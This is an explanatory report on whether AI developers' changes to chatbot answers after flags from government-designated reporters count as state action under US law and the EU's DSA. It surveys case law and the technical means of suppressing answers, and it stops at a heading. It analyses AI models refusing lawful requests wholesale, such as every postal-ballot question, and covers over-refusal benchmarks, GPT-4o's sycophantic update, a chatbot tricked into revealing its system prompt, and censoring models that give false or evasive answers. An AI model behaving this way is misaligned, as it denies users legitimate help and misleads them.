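# Government-designated reporters and state action when AI developers change what their models say

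## Reporters, flags and orders

Developers of AI models, the companies that train a model or control how it behaves, regularly change what their models say, sometimes in response to an outside report. Most of these reports come from ordinary users, but some come from a public authority, or from a private body that a law or an authority has designated to make them. In those cases, lawyers ask whether the change is the company's own act or an act of the state. In the United States, the answer determines whether constitutional limits apply. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates the duties of online intermediaries such as hosting services, online platforms and search engines, instead sets out in advance whose reports get priority and what a platform must do with them.

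Suppose a developer has opened a priority reporting channel for American election offices, and one of those offices has a duty under state law to counter false information about voting. The office reports an answer in which the chatbot told a voter that officials would reject a postal ballot if the voter forgot to date the outer envelope, which is no longer true in that state. The office explains the error and asks the developer to deal with it. It makes no threat, and it has no power to fine the company or compel a change. The developer's staff confirm that the answer is wrong and train the model further. The model stops giving the wrong answer, but it also starts replying that it cannot help with any question about postal ballots, including how to request one, when to send it back, and what to do if it never arrives.

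Chatbots do make mistakes about postal voting. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) is a study by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism. In June 2026 the researchers asked six chatbots about voting in ten states, in English and Spanish. Asked whether Pennsylvania voters are told about mistakes on their mail-in ballots, every model said in at least one language that a missing or incorrect envelope date could by itself invalidate the ballot, a rule that a 2025 court ruling had ended. But when the researchers asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, 77 percent of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42 percent of the Spanish ones. They asked each question only once per model, so the figures are rough, but a model that stops answering questions about postal voting withholds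 mostly good answers, at least in English.

A suppression is any change, whether by filter, instruction or retraining, that stops a model from giving an answer. A collateral refusal occurs when such a change makes the model decline a lawful request that the change was not meant to block, such as the voter's question about the deadline for returning a ballot.

The priority channel has a precedent on social media. Twitter, now X, ran a "Partner Support Portal" that gave selected government agencies and civil society groups a faster review of posts they reported. Election officials in at least 38 states had access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered the portal in *Rogan O'Handley v. Shirley Weber, et al* (2023), the nearest real case to the example. In November 2020 O'Handley, a lawyer and political commentator, posted a call for an audit of every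 California ballot and claimed that election fraud was rampant. A unit of the California Secretary of State's office reported the post through the portal. Twitter labelled the claim as disputed, limited access to the post and gave O'Handley a "strike". He received four more strikes over other posts, and Twitter suspended his account in February 2021.

Such channels are less developed for chatbots, and De la Fuente and colleagues urge developers to set up clearer ones for election officials. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT draws on voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials, so official knowledge shapes the answer before anybody has to complain.

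### From complaint to order

A flag is a report that a particular output or piece of content is illegal, false or harmful, and the recipient is legally free not to act on it. An order is a binding instruction from an authority with legal power to compel, and it can be challenged in court. The difference is legal force rather than tone, so an angry demand from a mayor with no power over the company is a flag, while a polite letter that invokes a statutory power to compel is an order.

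A designated reporter is a public or private body that a law or an authority has given a recognised role in flagging content or model behaviour. An invitation from a company does not make a body a designated reporter. Twitter gave California's officials access to the portal, but state law gave them the task of monitoring and counteracting false election information.

Reports can carry very different weight, and an ordinary user's complaint is at the low end. In 2020, anyone on Twitter could click "Report Tweet" and select an option for posts that mislead about an election, and Twitter could choose whether to read the report.

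Online platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, the reporters designated under Article 22 of the DSA. One is Child Focus, a private body that works against child abuse material online. Priority does not guarantee removal, because the platform must still check for itself whether the content is illegal, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026). National regulators had designated 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states by 6 November 2026, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*, and only a handful of them are public bodies.

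Officials can also notify a company of a problem. In August 2024, five US secretaries of state, whose office oversees elections in most states, wrote to Elon Musk because Grok, the chatbot on X, had wrongly stated that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states. They urged X to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, and mentioned no penalty (Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that X then changed Grok, which still answered election questions but first directed users to a different site, Vote.gov.

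Binding orders are at the top of the scale. Some national authorities in the EU can order platforms to act against illegal content, and Article 9 of the DSA covers such orders. For example, a market surveillance authority, which polices the safety of goods on sale, may have the power to order the removal of an illegal listing. In draft guidelines that Jahangir describes, the Commission advises national regulators to refuse trusted flagger status to such an authority, because a platform could not tell whether a message from it was a notice or an order.

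That worry points to the weakness of any such scale, which ranks reports by their legal force when their practical force may be quite different. California's election unit boasted that Facebook and Twitter had promptly removed 98 percent of the nearly 300 posts it flagged. The Ninth Circuit thought the figure showed only that the state and the companies had similar aims. The Commission considers it poor practice for a platform to treat a public body's notices as removal orders. A 98 percent rate could result from careful officials flagging only clear violations, or from a company that had stopped checking. Telling which would require knowing how the company treated equally good reports from ordinary users, and whether its staff ever disputed the official ones.

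### Why it matters who acted

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. The due process clauses forbid it to take life, liberty or property without fair procedure, which commonly means notice and a chance to be heard. Neither rule binds a private company. Under the Constitution, a newspaper may reject a letter because the editor dislikes its politics, and a developer may, without giving anyone a hearing, stop its chatbot from discussing ballots or football.

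In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court wrote that the Free Speech Clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". Two people had sued the private corporation that ran Manhattan's public access television channels, arguing that it had barred them from the channels for the views in a film they had made (*Harvard Law Review*, *First Amendment Leading Case*, 2019). They lost because the corporation was not the government.

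State action is conduct that the law attributes to the government, so that constitutional limits apply to it. Courts sometimes treat a private company's conduct as state action, for instance where the state compelled it. If a court attributes a developer's decision to the government, a voter who cannot get an answer about postal ballots may have a complaint about censorship rather than just about a product. The First Amendment then restrains the developer in that decision instead of protecting it.

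There are good reasons to allow some route to attribution but keep it narrow. If a private company's involvement always ruled out attribution, officials could obtain by request what the Constitution forbids them to enact. Informal pressure by officials on a private company to do what they cannot, or do not wish to, compel by law is called jawboning. But officials also have information that companies need. Daphne Keller, who dealt with such pressure for a decade as a lawyer at Google, pointed out in a post for the Knight Institute (2023) that the state is uniquely placed to say where the polling stations are. A rule that treated every correction from an election office as suspected censorship would leave the chatbot giving Pennsylvanians wrong information about their envelopes.

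### The argument in five premises

Anyone who wants to show that the suppression in the example was an unconstitutional act of the state has to establish five things:

1. The reporter acts for the state.
2. The flag caused the change to the model.
3. The official role went beyond persuasion.
4. Somebody lost protected expression.
5. Someone can bring the claim.

The argument fails if any one condition fails, and some conditions are harder to meet than others. The example easily satisfies the first, since the office was doing its statutory job through an official channel. But the textbook chapter *Free Speech and Social Media* explains that the First Amendment binds public employees only in their official capacity, so a county clerk who goes home and reports a chatbot's answer from a personal account is acting as a private user.

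Causation is complicated in the example. The office reported one wrong claim about envelopes, and the developer retrained its model to avoid the whole subject. The retraining would not have happened without the flag, but the office did not ask for silence and may not have wanted it. American courts can be fairly relaxed about such indirect links at the start of a lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit accepted that O'Handley's suspension was traceable to the state's flag, although three months, a new enforcement policy and four further strikes came between them. At that stage, the court had to take as true the allegation that Twitter had never disciplined O'Handley before the flag. A plaintiff who had to prove the link would find it harder, especially with a model, because one round of training may respond to many reports at once.

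Most of the American cases depend on the third premise. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not coerce it. Coercion is conduct that can reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action. It is disputed whether pressure short of a threat can also be impermissible. Keller thinks it can, because a test of coercion alone does not restrain the state when a company is indifferent or eager to please. This objection is especially strong for chatbots. A developer probably loses almost nothing by dropping the topic of postal ballots from a general-purpose model, so officials would not need to threaten it. A priority channel is a standing programme of requests, and Volokh (2024), in *The Future of Government Pressure on Social Media Platforms*, raises the possibility, without committing to it, that courts might tolerate an occasional request but look harder at such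 a programme.

The fourth premise raises a problem that O'Handley's case did not have, because a tweet is its author's speech. When a chatbot stops explaining how to vote by post, the loss might fall on the developer or on the voter who wanted the answer. The wrong statement about envelopes also has a weaker claim to protection than the correct ones that disappeared with it.

The last premise concerns standing, which requires a person who sues to show an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. O'Handley could point to a label on a particular post and a suspended account. The voter in the example sees a polite refusal and has no way of knowing that an election office wrote to anyone. A similar problem arose in Israel's *Adalah* case, which Keller describes, after a government unit asked platforms to remove posts as terrorist content. Nobody had told the affected users about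 the state's role in the removals, the unit had kept no record of the removed content, and the Israeli Supreme Court found the evidence insufficient.

### Three separate questions

People often confuse three questions in disputes about flags: whether the official broke the law, whether the reporter is part of the government, and whether the developer became a state actor. The answers can differ, as they did in O'Handley's case. The office that sent the flag was plainly part of the government, and the Ninth Circuit treated its flagging as an act of the state by definition. Twitter had not become a state actor, because it had applied its own rules and judgment to a request it was free to ignore. The officials had broken no federal law, because officials may make requests as long as they don't threaten.

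O'Handley's due process claim against the Secretary of State failed at once, because the harm it alleged came from Twitter's decisions, which were not the state's. His free speech claim survived that step, because it could rest on what the officials had done themselves, but it failed on the merits. The Ninth Circuit later rejected a similar complaint in the same way, after YouTube removed a video on election integrity by the activist group Judicial Watch following a message from the same office.

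An official can also break the law even when the company involved remains a private actor. Volokh recounts that a federal appeals court ruled against the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, who had written to Visa and Mastercard to press them to cut off Backpage, a site that carried sex advertisements. Backpage did not have to show that the card companies had become part of the government. In the Knight Institute post, Keller advises keeping users' rights against the state separate from their rights against the platform, because a claim against the company may fail due to its editorial rights or statutory immunities while the claim against the officials goes ahead. So a voter might have a case against the election office but none against the chatbot's developer.

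An election office is clearly part of the government, but a private hotline that an authority has designated is harder to classify. In *Halleck*, the city had designated a private corporation to run the channels. According to the legal publisher Justia's summary (2019), the Supreme Court likened this to a government licence or contract, neither of which makes a private body a state actor unless it performs a traditional and exclusive public function. So if a private hotline had sent the message about the envelopes, its official designation alone would not make the flag an act of the state.

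## How a flagged answer becomes a change to the model

The developer cannot simply delete the sentence the election office complained about, because a language model generates each answer anew from billions of numerical weights set in training. The mistake about undated envelopes can therefore recur in other words, in Spanish, or in an answer about something else. To act on the flag, the developer has to change the model policy, meaning the written or trained-in rules that determine what the model will and will not say. The developer can filter the model's inputs and outputs, rewrite its standing instructions, train it further, try to remove some of its knowledge, or withdraw it.

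### Five ways to act on a flag

A filter is separate software that checks the user's question, the model's answer or both, and blocks whatever matches. Some filters use lists of words, and others use classifiers, which are smaller models that score a text for one kind of content. Since a filter doesn't change the model's weights, a developer can add a word list within hours and remove it just as fast.

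Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, tested the filters on five chatbot services in March 2025. They asked each service 80 potentially sensitive questions in English and two forms of written Chinese, repeated each version five times, and decrypted the traffic between the service and their browser. The most lenient service blocked 14 of the 240 versions at least once, and the strictest blocked 186. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen who leads China, the answer reached the browser, and then a security warning replaced it on screen. Filters that checked the model's output were inconsistent, and of the 349 queries that lost an answer this way, only 29 lost it in all five runs. Users could not always tell that a filter was at work, because when DeepSeek's filter blocked a question, the message on screen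 looked like the model's own refusal.

A system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Users normally don't see it. After the flag about envelopes, the developer could add the current rule there, or tell the model to send voters to the state's election website. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, and began withdrawing the update the next day. The blogger Simon Willison could compare the old and new prompts only because someone had tricked the chatbot into revealing both.

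The developer in the postal-ballot case used fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen examples. The examples could show the correct answer about envelopes, or they could show a refusal. A refusal is easier to write, never goes out of date and cannot be wrong in another state, so a busy developer might prefer it. A few thousand examples can change a model's answers on a whole subject. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time.

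Fine-tuning takes longer than adding a filter because the new version has to pass tests. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year to May 2025, each combining many small adjustments. A developer that has kept the older weights can go back to them, but it then loses the update's other improvements.

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from the model. The developer assembles a forget set of texts containing the unwanted knowledge and usually a retain set of texts the model should handle as well as before. One simple method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the forget set, making the model less likely to produce those texts. A related technique, knowledge editing, alters the weights to replace one fact with another. Plain unlearning suits the envelope error badly because the model is repeating a rule that used to be correct, and unlearning would remove that rule without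 teaching the new one.

The developer can also withdraw the model and restore an earlier version. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about 24 hours, and it worked because the latest update had introduced the fault. Restoring an earlier version probably wouldn't fix the mistake about envelopes, since that version's training data would be even older.

| Response | Speed | What it affects | Can the developer undo it? | What an outsider sees |
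|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Hours for a word list, longer for a classifier | Matching text in products that use the filter | Yes, quickly | A warning, or what looks like an ordinary refusal |
| System prompt | Hours | Every conversation in one product | Yes, quickly | Different answers; the text itself only if it leaks |
| Fine-tuning | Days to months | Potentially everything the model does | Yes, by restoring older weights, but not in copies that others have downloaded | Different answers |
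| Unlearning or editing | Days to months | The target, its neighbours and sometimes distant subjects | As for fine-tuning | Missing or worse answers |
| Withdrawal | About a day | Every user of that version | Yes | Usually obvious |

### Removing a post and changing a model

Twitter's label on O'Handley's tweet affected only that tweet, and he could see it and complain, whereas a change to a model applies to every user and to questions they have not yet asked. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans turn to AI for election information, so a model's refusal to answer questions about postal ballots could affect many of them in the weeks before a vote.

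A chatbot's refusal is harder to see than a deleted post. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it. Since 2024 Meta has told users why it removed their post, including when a government asked for the removal. That reform came from the Oversight Board, the outside experts who review Meta's content decisions. A chatbot's answer has no author for the developer to notify, and a user may assume that the chatbot never discussed the subject.

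The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) adds that one model may run its developer's own chatbot, a bank's customer service tool and another company's writing app. The other firms can add their own restrictions, but they may find it hard to lift one built into the model. Social media companies can also block a post in one country and leave it up elsewhere. This precision matters for voting rules, which differ between states. If a neighbouring state still rejects undated envelopes, the sentence the election office flagged is correct there, and a filter that matches it will block a correct answer.

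### How many blocks would be mistakes

Suppose a chatbot handles one billion exchanges a day, and 10,000 of them contain the false claim about envelopes. The developer installs a filter that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the rest. Each day the filter correctly blocks 9,500 exchanges and wrongly blocks 999,990, so about 99 percent of its blocks are errors.

The cause is the rarity of the target. If *N* is the number of exchanges, *n* the number with the false claim, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly blocks, then the share of blocks that are errors is *f*(*N* − *n*) / (*f*(*N* − *n*) + *cn*). Catching every false claim would barely change the result, but lowering *f* changes it a great deal:

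| Other exchanges wrongly blocked | Wrong blocks a day | Share of all blocks that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 million | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1 million | 99.1% |
| 0.01% | about 100,000 | 91.3% |
| 0.001% | about 10,000 | 51.3% |
| 0.0001% | about 1,000 | 9.5% |

For most of its blocks to be right, a filter must wrongly block fewer than one in about 105,000 harmless exchanges. Good filters are still far from that rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built to catch requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. It flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for its predecessor. At the lower rate, a filter for the envelope claim would block 500,000 exchanges a day in the example. Even if those included all 9,500 it could be expected to catch, 98 percent of its blocks would be wrong.

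An average error rate also doesn't show which subjects the errors affect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge exam and 26 percent of those in a harder one, though larger classifiers generally did better. A voting filter's errors would probably be concentrated in exchanges about ballots. If two million of the day's exchanges were about postal voting and all 500,000 wrong blocks fell among them, the filter would stop about a quarter of the harmless exchanges on that subject.

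Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the harm. A developer may accept many wrongly blocked questions to stop one usable recipe for a nerve agent. Most voters who believe the false claim about envelopes will write the date, although someone who has already posted an undated ballot may conclude that it won't count. Blocking half a million questions about deadlines and lost ballots could easily do more damage than the false claim.

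### Damage around the target

Retraining avoids the need for a separate filter but has a similar problem, because it can make a model refuse harmless questions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes earlier benchmarks, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, that measured how often models refuse harmless questions containing alarming words. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), researchers gave three small open models safety training. Two of them then resisted more than 90 percent of harmful requests, but refusals of harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20 percent. When the researchers followed one model through its training, the unwanted refusals appeared early, so less training might not avoid them.

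*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation. The researchers took harmful training examples, removed the words that made them harmful, and treated the remaining phrasing as a possible trigger. The harmless questions that a model refused were closer to these triggers in its internal representations than those it answered. If the developer trained the model to refuse the envelope claim, nearly all the training examples would mention postal ballots, and the model could learn to refuse whenever those words came up. That would produce the collateral refusals in the example even if no one had decided to drop the subject.

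How far the refusals spread depends partly on how strongly the developer tries to increase them. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, raised refusals in a version of Qwen by adding a calculated signal to its internal activity while it ran, without retraining it. The unmodified model refused 25 percent of questions on world politics. They raised that to nearly 50 percent with minimal effect on 100 general prompts, and to 72 percent with a modest effect. When they aimed for 100 percent, the model also refused most of the general prompts. A developer that insists on never seeing the envelope error again is aiming for something like that 100 percent.

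Training on good answers can also have side effects, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained seven chat models three times each on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. All 21 resulting models became more willing to help with harmful requests, by a median of 22 percentage points. Training on narrow exercises such as school mathematics mostly left refusals unchanged. Training on corrections about ballots might have either effect, so the developer would have to retest safeguards unrelated to voting.

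Unlearning also damages what a model knows about other material, especially material close to the target. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, built 100 forget sets (the texts to be unlearned) from Wikipedia passages on ten subjects and applied three unlearning methods to two open models. In every combination, the average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on the rest of the same subject, and smaller still, but present, on other subjects. With gradient ascent on one version of Llama, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 points on the target, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 elsewhere. Gradient ascent is a crude method that did far more harm than the other two, and the researchers checked accuracy only in this setting. They could predict much of the damage before unlearning, mainly by comparing the forget set with the texts at risk. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026)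 reports the same pattern, with greater losses on texts that the model represents as similar to the removed ones.

Removing one piece of knowledge from a model can damage others, partly because a network stores related knowledge in shared structure. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested this on six small models trained on Wikipedia, which differed in how separately they stored biology from everything else. At the same level of forgetting, the models with the cleanest separation lost about four times less of their other knowledge under two of three methods, and 1.3 times less under the third. A commercial model is unlikely to store envelope dates separately from return deadlines. The developer also can't judge the damage by asking the flagged question again. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning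 methods on four models and found that methods that seemed to remove knowledge equally well could cause very different damage.

### Models built under state information controls

Researchers chose what the models in these experiments should refuse, while China shows what models do when the state makes that choice. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to keep illegal content out of their models' answers by screening and retraining, and a regulator can punish companies that fail to do so. This report classifies these requirements as orders. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered with the regulator, according to the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS).

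Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10 and 60 percent of the questions, and the five from elsewhere refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. Some models gave false answers instead of refusing, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which is evidence against the idea that the Chinese models were simply weaker. The least restrictive of the four dated from before the 2023 rules. Pan and Xu caution that such a comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals.

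Liu and colleagues asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place in the request. The setting was China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of the fictional ones. American models refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. When the researchers compared Chinese and American models on seriously harmful requests, the Chinese models' extra caution about politics was not statistically significant, so the evidence for it comes from the matched requests.

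The Chinese models also refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Research on Chinese social media has found that human censors often leave criticism alone and concentrate on calls to act together. When asked to classify the critical requests, three of the four models correctly labelled 95 percent as not organising anyone, but the models' refusals did not reflect that distinction. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer facing penalties may find it easier to refuse broadly than to copy the state's distinctions, but they cannot rule out spillover from safety training or the influence of the training data.

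An American election office cannot fine anyone, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to the postal-ballot case. Their breadth is more relevant, because a developer that wants to avoid trouble may suppress more than any official asked for.

Some suppression is easy to miss. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, 23 percent of the political answers dodged the request without refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English. Lijffijt and De Bie (2025) call outright refusals hard censorship and selective omissions soft censorship. They found some of both in 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia, and the censorship was mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience.

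One country's restrictions may also affect the answers models give elsewhere. In March 2026 the Oversight Board collected 13,524 answers to English prompts sent from Australia to ten commercial models by six developers, five of them American. The models refused 34 percent of requests for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in five countries that punish such criticism, and 14 percent for five countries that do not. Osmonbekov notes that two of the models refused none of these requests, so a developer can evidently avoid the pattern. The Board could not determine whether training data, safety training or deliberate rules caused the pattern.

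### Why one flag is hard to trace

A voter who notices that the chatbot has stopped discussing postal ballots, and suspects the election office is responsible, could establish that the chatbot avoids the topic. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. The tool found 83 percent of the topics on one model's published list, while asking the model for its forbidden topics found 77 percent.

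Outsiders can also detect roughly when a model changed. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. They also asked some providers about earlier suspected changes and report replies from two, Lambda and Nebius AI, which both declined to share details. Knowing when a model changed doesn't show why, since providers alter models for safety, to cut costs or to adjust their infrastructure, often without notice, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

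The model's own explanation does not help either. In the Oversight Board's tests, some models refused to make a flyer, citing a policy against criticising named leaders, and then made the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The refusals also do not show whether the developer was protecting users or pleasing officials. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a request and checking whether the model then complies. That might show that a refusal was political, but not who had requested it.

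Even the developer may struggle to tell what caused a change in its model's answers. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes several changes that each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. If a developer trained on the election office's report alongside thousands of user complaints and a general push for caution about elections, the refusals might come from any of the three or from the combination.

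To test whether the office's report changed the model's answers, the developer could train the model again without the report and compare, but chance alone can also change the results. In the fine-tuning experiments with Alpaca and other data, researchers trained the same model on the same data with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Compliance with harmful requests differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. The developer would therefore need several runs with the report and several without it, and only the developer has the data to do them. A filter or a new line in the system prompt is easier to trace, because staff usually write it for one purpose on a particular day. A plaintiff who could obtain the developer's records might find the election office's message attached to it.

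## When official pressure becomes unconstitutional coercion

Even if the voter's lawyers could trace the change to the election office's message, they would still have to show that the office coerced the developer rather than persuaded it. American courts start from a 1963 case about paperback books, in which a public body worked much like a designated reporter. Its members read publications, decided which were harmful and notified the companies that distributed them.

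### A commission with no power to punish

In 1956 the Rhode Island legislature created the Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. Its job was to educate the public about obscene or corrupting publications, investigate violations and recommend prosecutions, but it had no power to ban books or fine shops. The first five members were a priest, a minister, a rabbi, a retired librarian and a hardware store owner, according to Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026).

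In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court described how a Rhode Island commission wrote to distributors when a majority of its members found a book or magazine "objectionable" for readers under 18. Max Silverstein & Sons, which supplied four New York publishers' paperbacks to most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. Most of the listed titles were magazines such as *Playboy*, but the commission also listed the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*.

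In the first notice, the commission told Silverstein that police chiefs had the list "with the order" that nobody sell the titles to minors, and that the attorney general would act "in case of non-compliance". The commission had no power to give such an order, and the attorney general did not have to act. The commission later softened the wording and told distributors that their cooperation would make it unnecessary to recommend prosecution.

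A police officer usually visited Silverstein soon after each notice to ask what he had done. By then he had normally stopped filling orders for the listed titles, sent staff round the shops to collect unsold copies, and returned them to the publishers. In one notice the commission also asked him to use the list as a guide to "other similar publications not named", so he had to guess what else the commissioners would dislike. He had some grounds for worry, since Reason reports that police in Newport seized 30 copies of listed magazines from a newsstand and charged a bookseller with selling *Peyton Place* to a 17-year-old.

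The publishers sued. Rhode Island's highest court found no censorship, because Silverstein was free to ignore the notices and had nothing to fear from a prosecution if the books were not obscene. The US Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Brennan agreed that Silverstein could have refused without breaking any law, but wrote that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The notices were worded almost like orders, Silverstein reasonably took them that way, and police visits followed. The Court called this a system of informal censorship. It objected that publishers got no hearing before the commission listed a book and no chance to have a judge review the listing.

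The attorney general had conceded that several listed books were not obscene, but the Court did not determine which of the listed books the Constitution protected. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026) that this omission matters because the commission's offence was to use a method likely to suppress protected books, whether or not any particular book was protected.

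Like the commission, the election office in the postal-ballot example has a task under state law, a regular way of reaching the company, and no power to punish it. But the office explained what was wrong with the answer about envelopes, whereas the commission sent only lists of titles, and Brennan counted the lack of explanation against it. The office also did not mention a prosecutor or send police. And the Court left officers free to consult distributors privately when the officers genuinely want to help the distributors comply with the law.

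### Twenty-two songs

Companies may give in to much vaguer threats. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio stations, published a notice about songs that tended "to promote or glorify the use of illegal drugs". It suggested that a station that kept playing them might not be operating in the public interest, as it must to keep its licence. The FCC's chairman was asked in Congress what he would do about a station that played such a song, and he said he would probably vote to take its licence away.

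A few weeks after the notice, an FCC bureau gave broadcasters a list of 22 songs. Stations across the country dropped them without waiting for further action. Some also stopped playing all songs by particular artists, whatever their subject. Lakier takes this account from an opinion by David Bazelon, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington.

Some stations dropped whole artists, much as the model refuses every question about postal ballots. Nobody at the FCC had listed the artists' other songs, but the stations had little reason to work out exactly which ones were risky. Lakier explains that a station loses almost nothing by dropping 22 songs but could lose its business if it lost its licence. She contrasts this with President Kennedy's 1962 campaign against steel companies, when he threatened antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to hold prices down.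 The companies raised their prices again within a year because obeying him cost them money. The developer in the example is more like the radio station, so courts that look only for heavy threats would probably miss the threats that work on it.

### Intent or force

After *Bantam Books*, the Supreme Court did not decide another case on informal censorship for six decades. Lakier argues that lower courts divided in the meantime. Some judges looked mainly at what the official was trying to do, while others also required a threat strong enough that the company could not reasonably resist it.

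Federal appeals courts have reached different results in two cases over officials' letters about billboards. In *R.C. Maxwell Co. v. New Hope* (1984), a borough's manager wrote to a bank urging it to remove billboards from its land and mentioning possible legal proceedings. The bank hoped to develop the site, and the bank's manager testified that it wanted to stay in the council's "good graces". The court dismissed the case anyway, because the borough could threaten only civil proceedings under a zoning ordinance it had not yet drafted. In *Okwedy v. Molinari* (2003), the president of Staten Island wrote to a billboard company about a religious group's anti-gay signs and reminded the company that it derived "substantial economic benefits" from its billboards there. He had no direct authority over billboards, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, let the case proceed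 because a jury could find an implied threat.

Intent can matter even when an official says nothing. In 1968 a federal court considered a New York policy of stationing uniformed police officers all day in shops that sold racy books. The officers made no requests and refused to explain themselves, and sales in some shops fell by half. The city claimed to be looking for illegal sales under the counter, but the judge asked why officers doing that would wear uniforms, and concluded that the city wanted to frighten customers away.

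At the other extreme, a court in Washington dismissed a claim by Mumia Abu-Jamal, a death row inmate whom National Public Radio had engaged as a commentator and then dropped. He alleged that members of Congress had threatened the network's funding. The judge held that even if this were true, the members had no legal control over the network, and it could have refused to comply.

The judges in *Maxwell* required force because they worried that if the Constitution governed every business decision made to please the community, businesses would have little room to make their own choices. Justice John Marshall Harlan had made a related point in his dissent in *Bantam Books*, writing that distributors could defend their books in court and that doing so was "one of the painful obligations of citizenship". Lakier groups the Ninth Circuit's ruling against O'Handley with these stricter opinions, because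 the judges required pressure that would "overwhelm" the company.

The choice of test can decide a case, as it probably did in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015). Sheriff Thomas Dart wrote to Visa and Mastercard, asking them to "immediately cease and desist" from processing payments for ads on the advertising site Backpage. He cited the federal money-laundering law and asked for a contact at each company within a week. Volokh quotes a memo in which Dart's staff had proposed sending "reminders" of the companies' possible liability. Staff then phoned to say that Dart was about to hold a press conference and that its tone would change if the companies cut ties with Backpage, which both did.

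The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, ruled against Dart even though he could not prosecute anyone for money laundering and company executives denied that he had coerced them. It held that a threat can be unlawful even if it is empty and the recipient ignores it. A court that required overwhelming force might well have ruled for him.

Several appeals courts came to organise the inquiry around four factors:

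- the official's tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient;
- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

Applying the factors to Dart's campaign gives a mixed result. His tone was commanding, and he alluded to prosecution and bad publicity, but he had no authority over the card companies in the matter. The evidence about perception also conflicted, because employees at one company had compared his conduct to blackmail while executives denied any coercion. The factors have no fixed weights, so a judge can reach either result. In *Missouri v. Biden* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas and Louisiana, gave authority so much weight that it treated polite FBI requests as coercive simply because they came from a powerful law enforcement agency. The Supreme Court later reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs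 lacked standing.

### NRA v. Vullo

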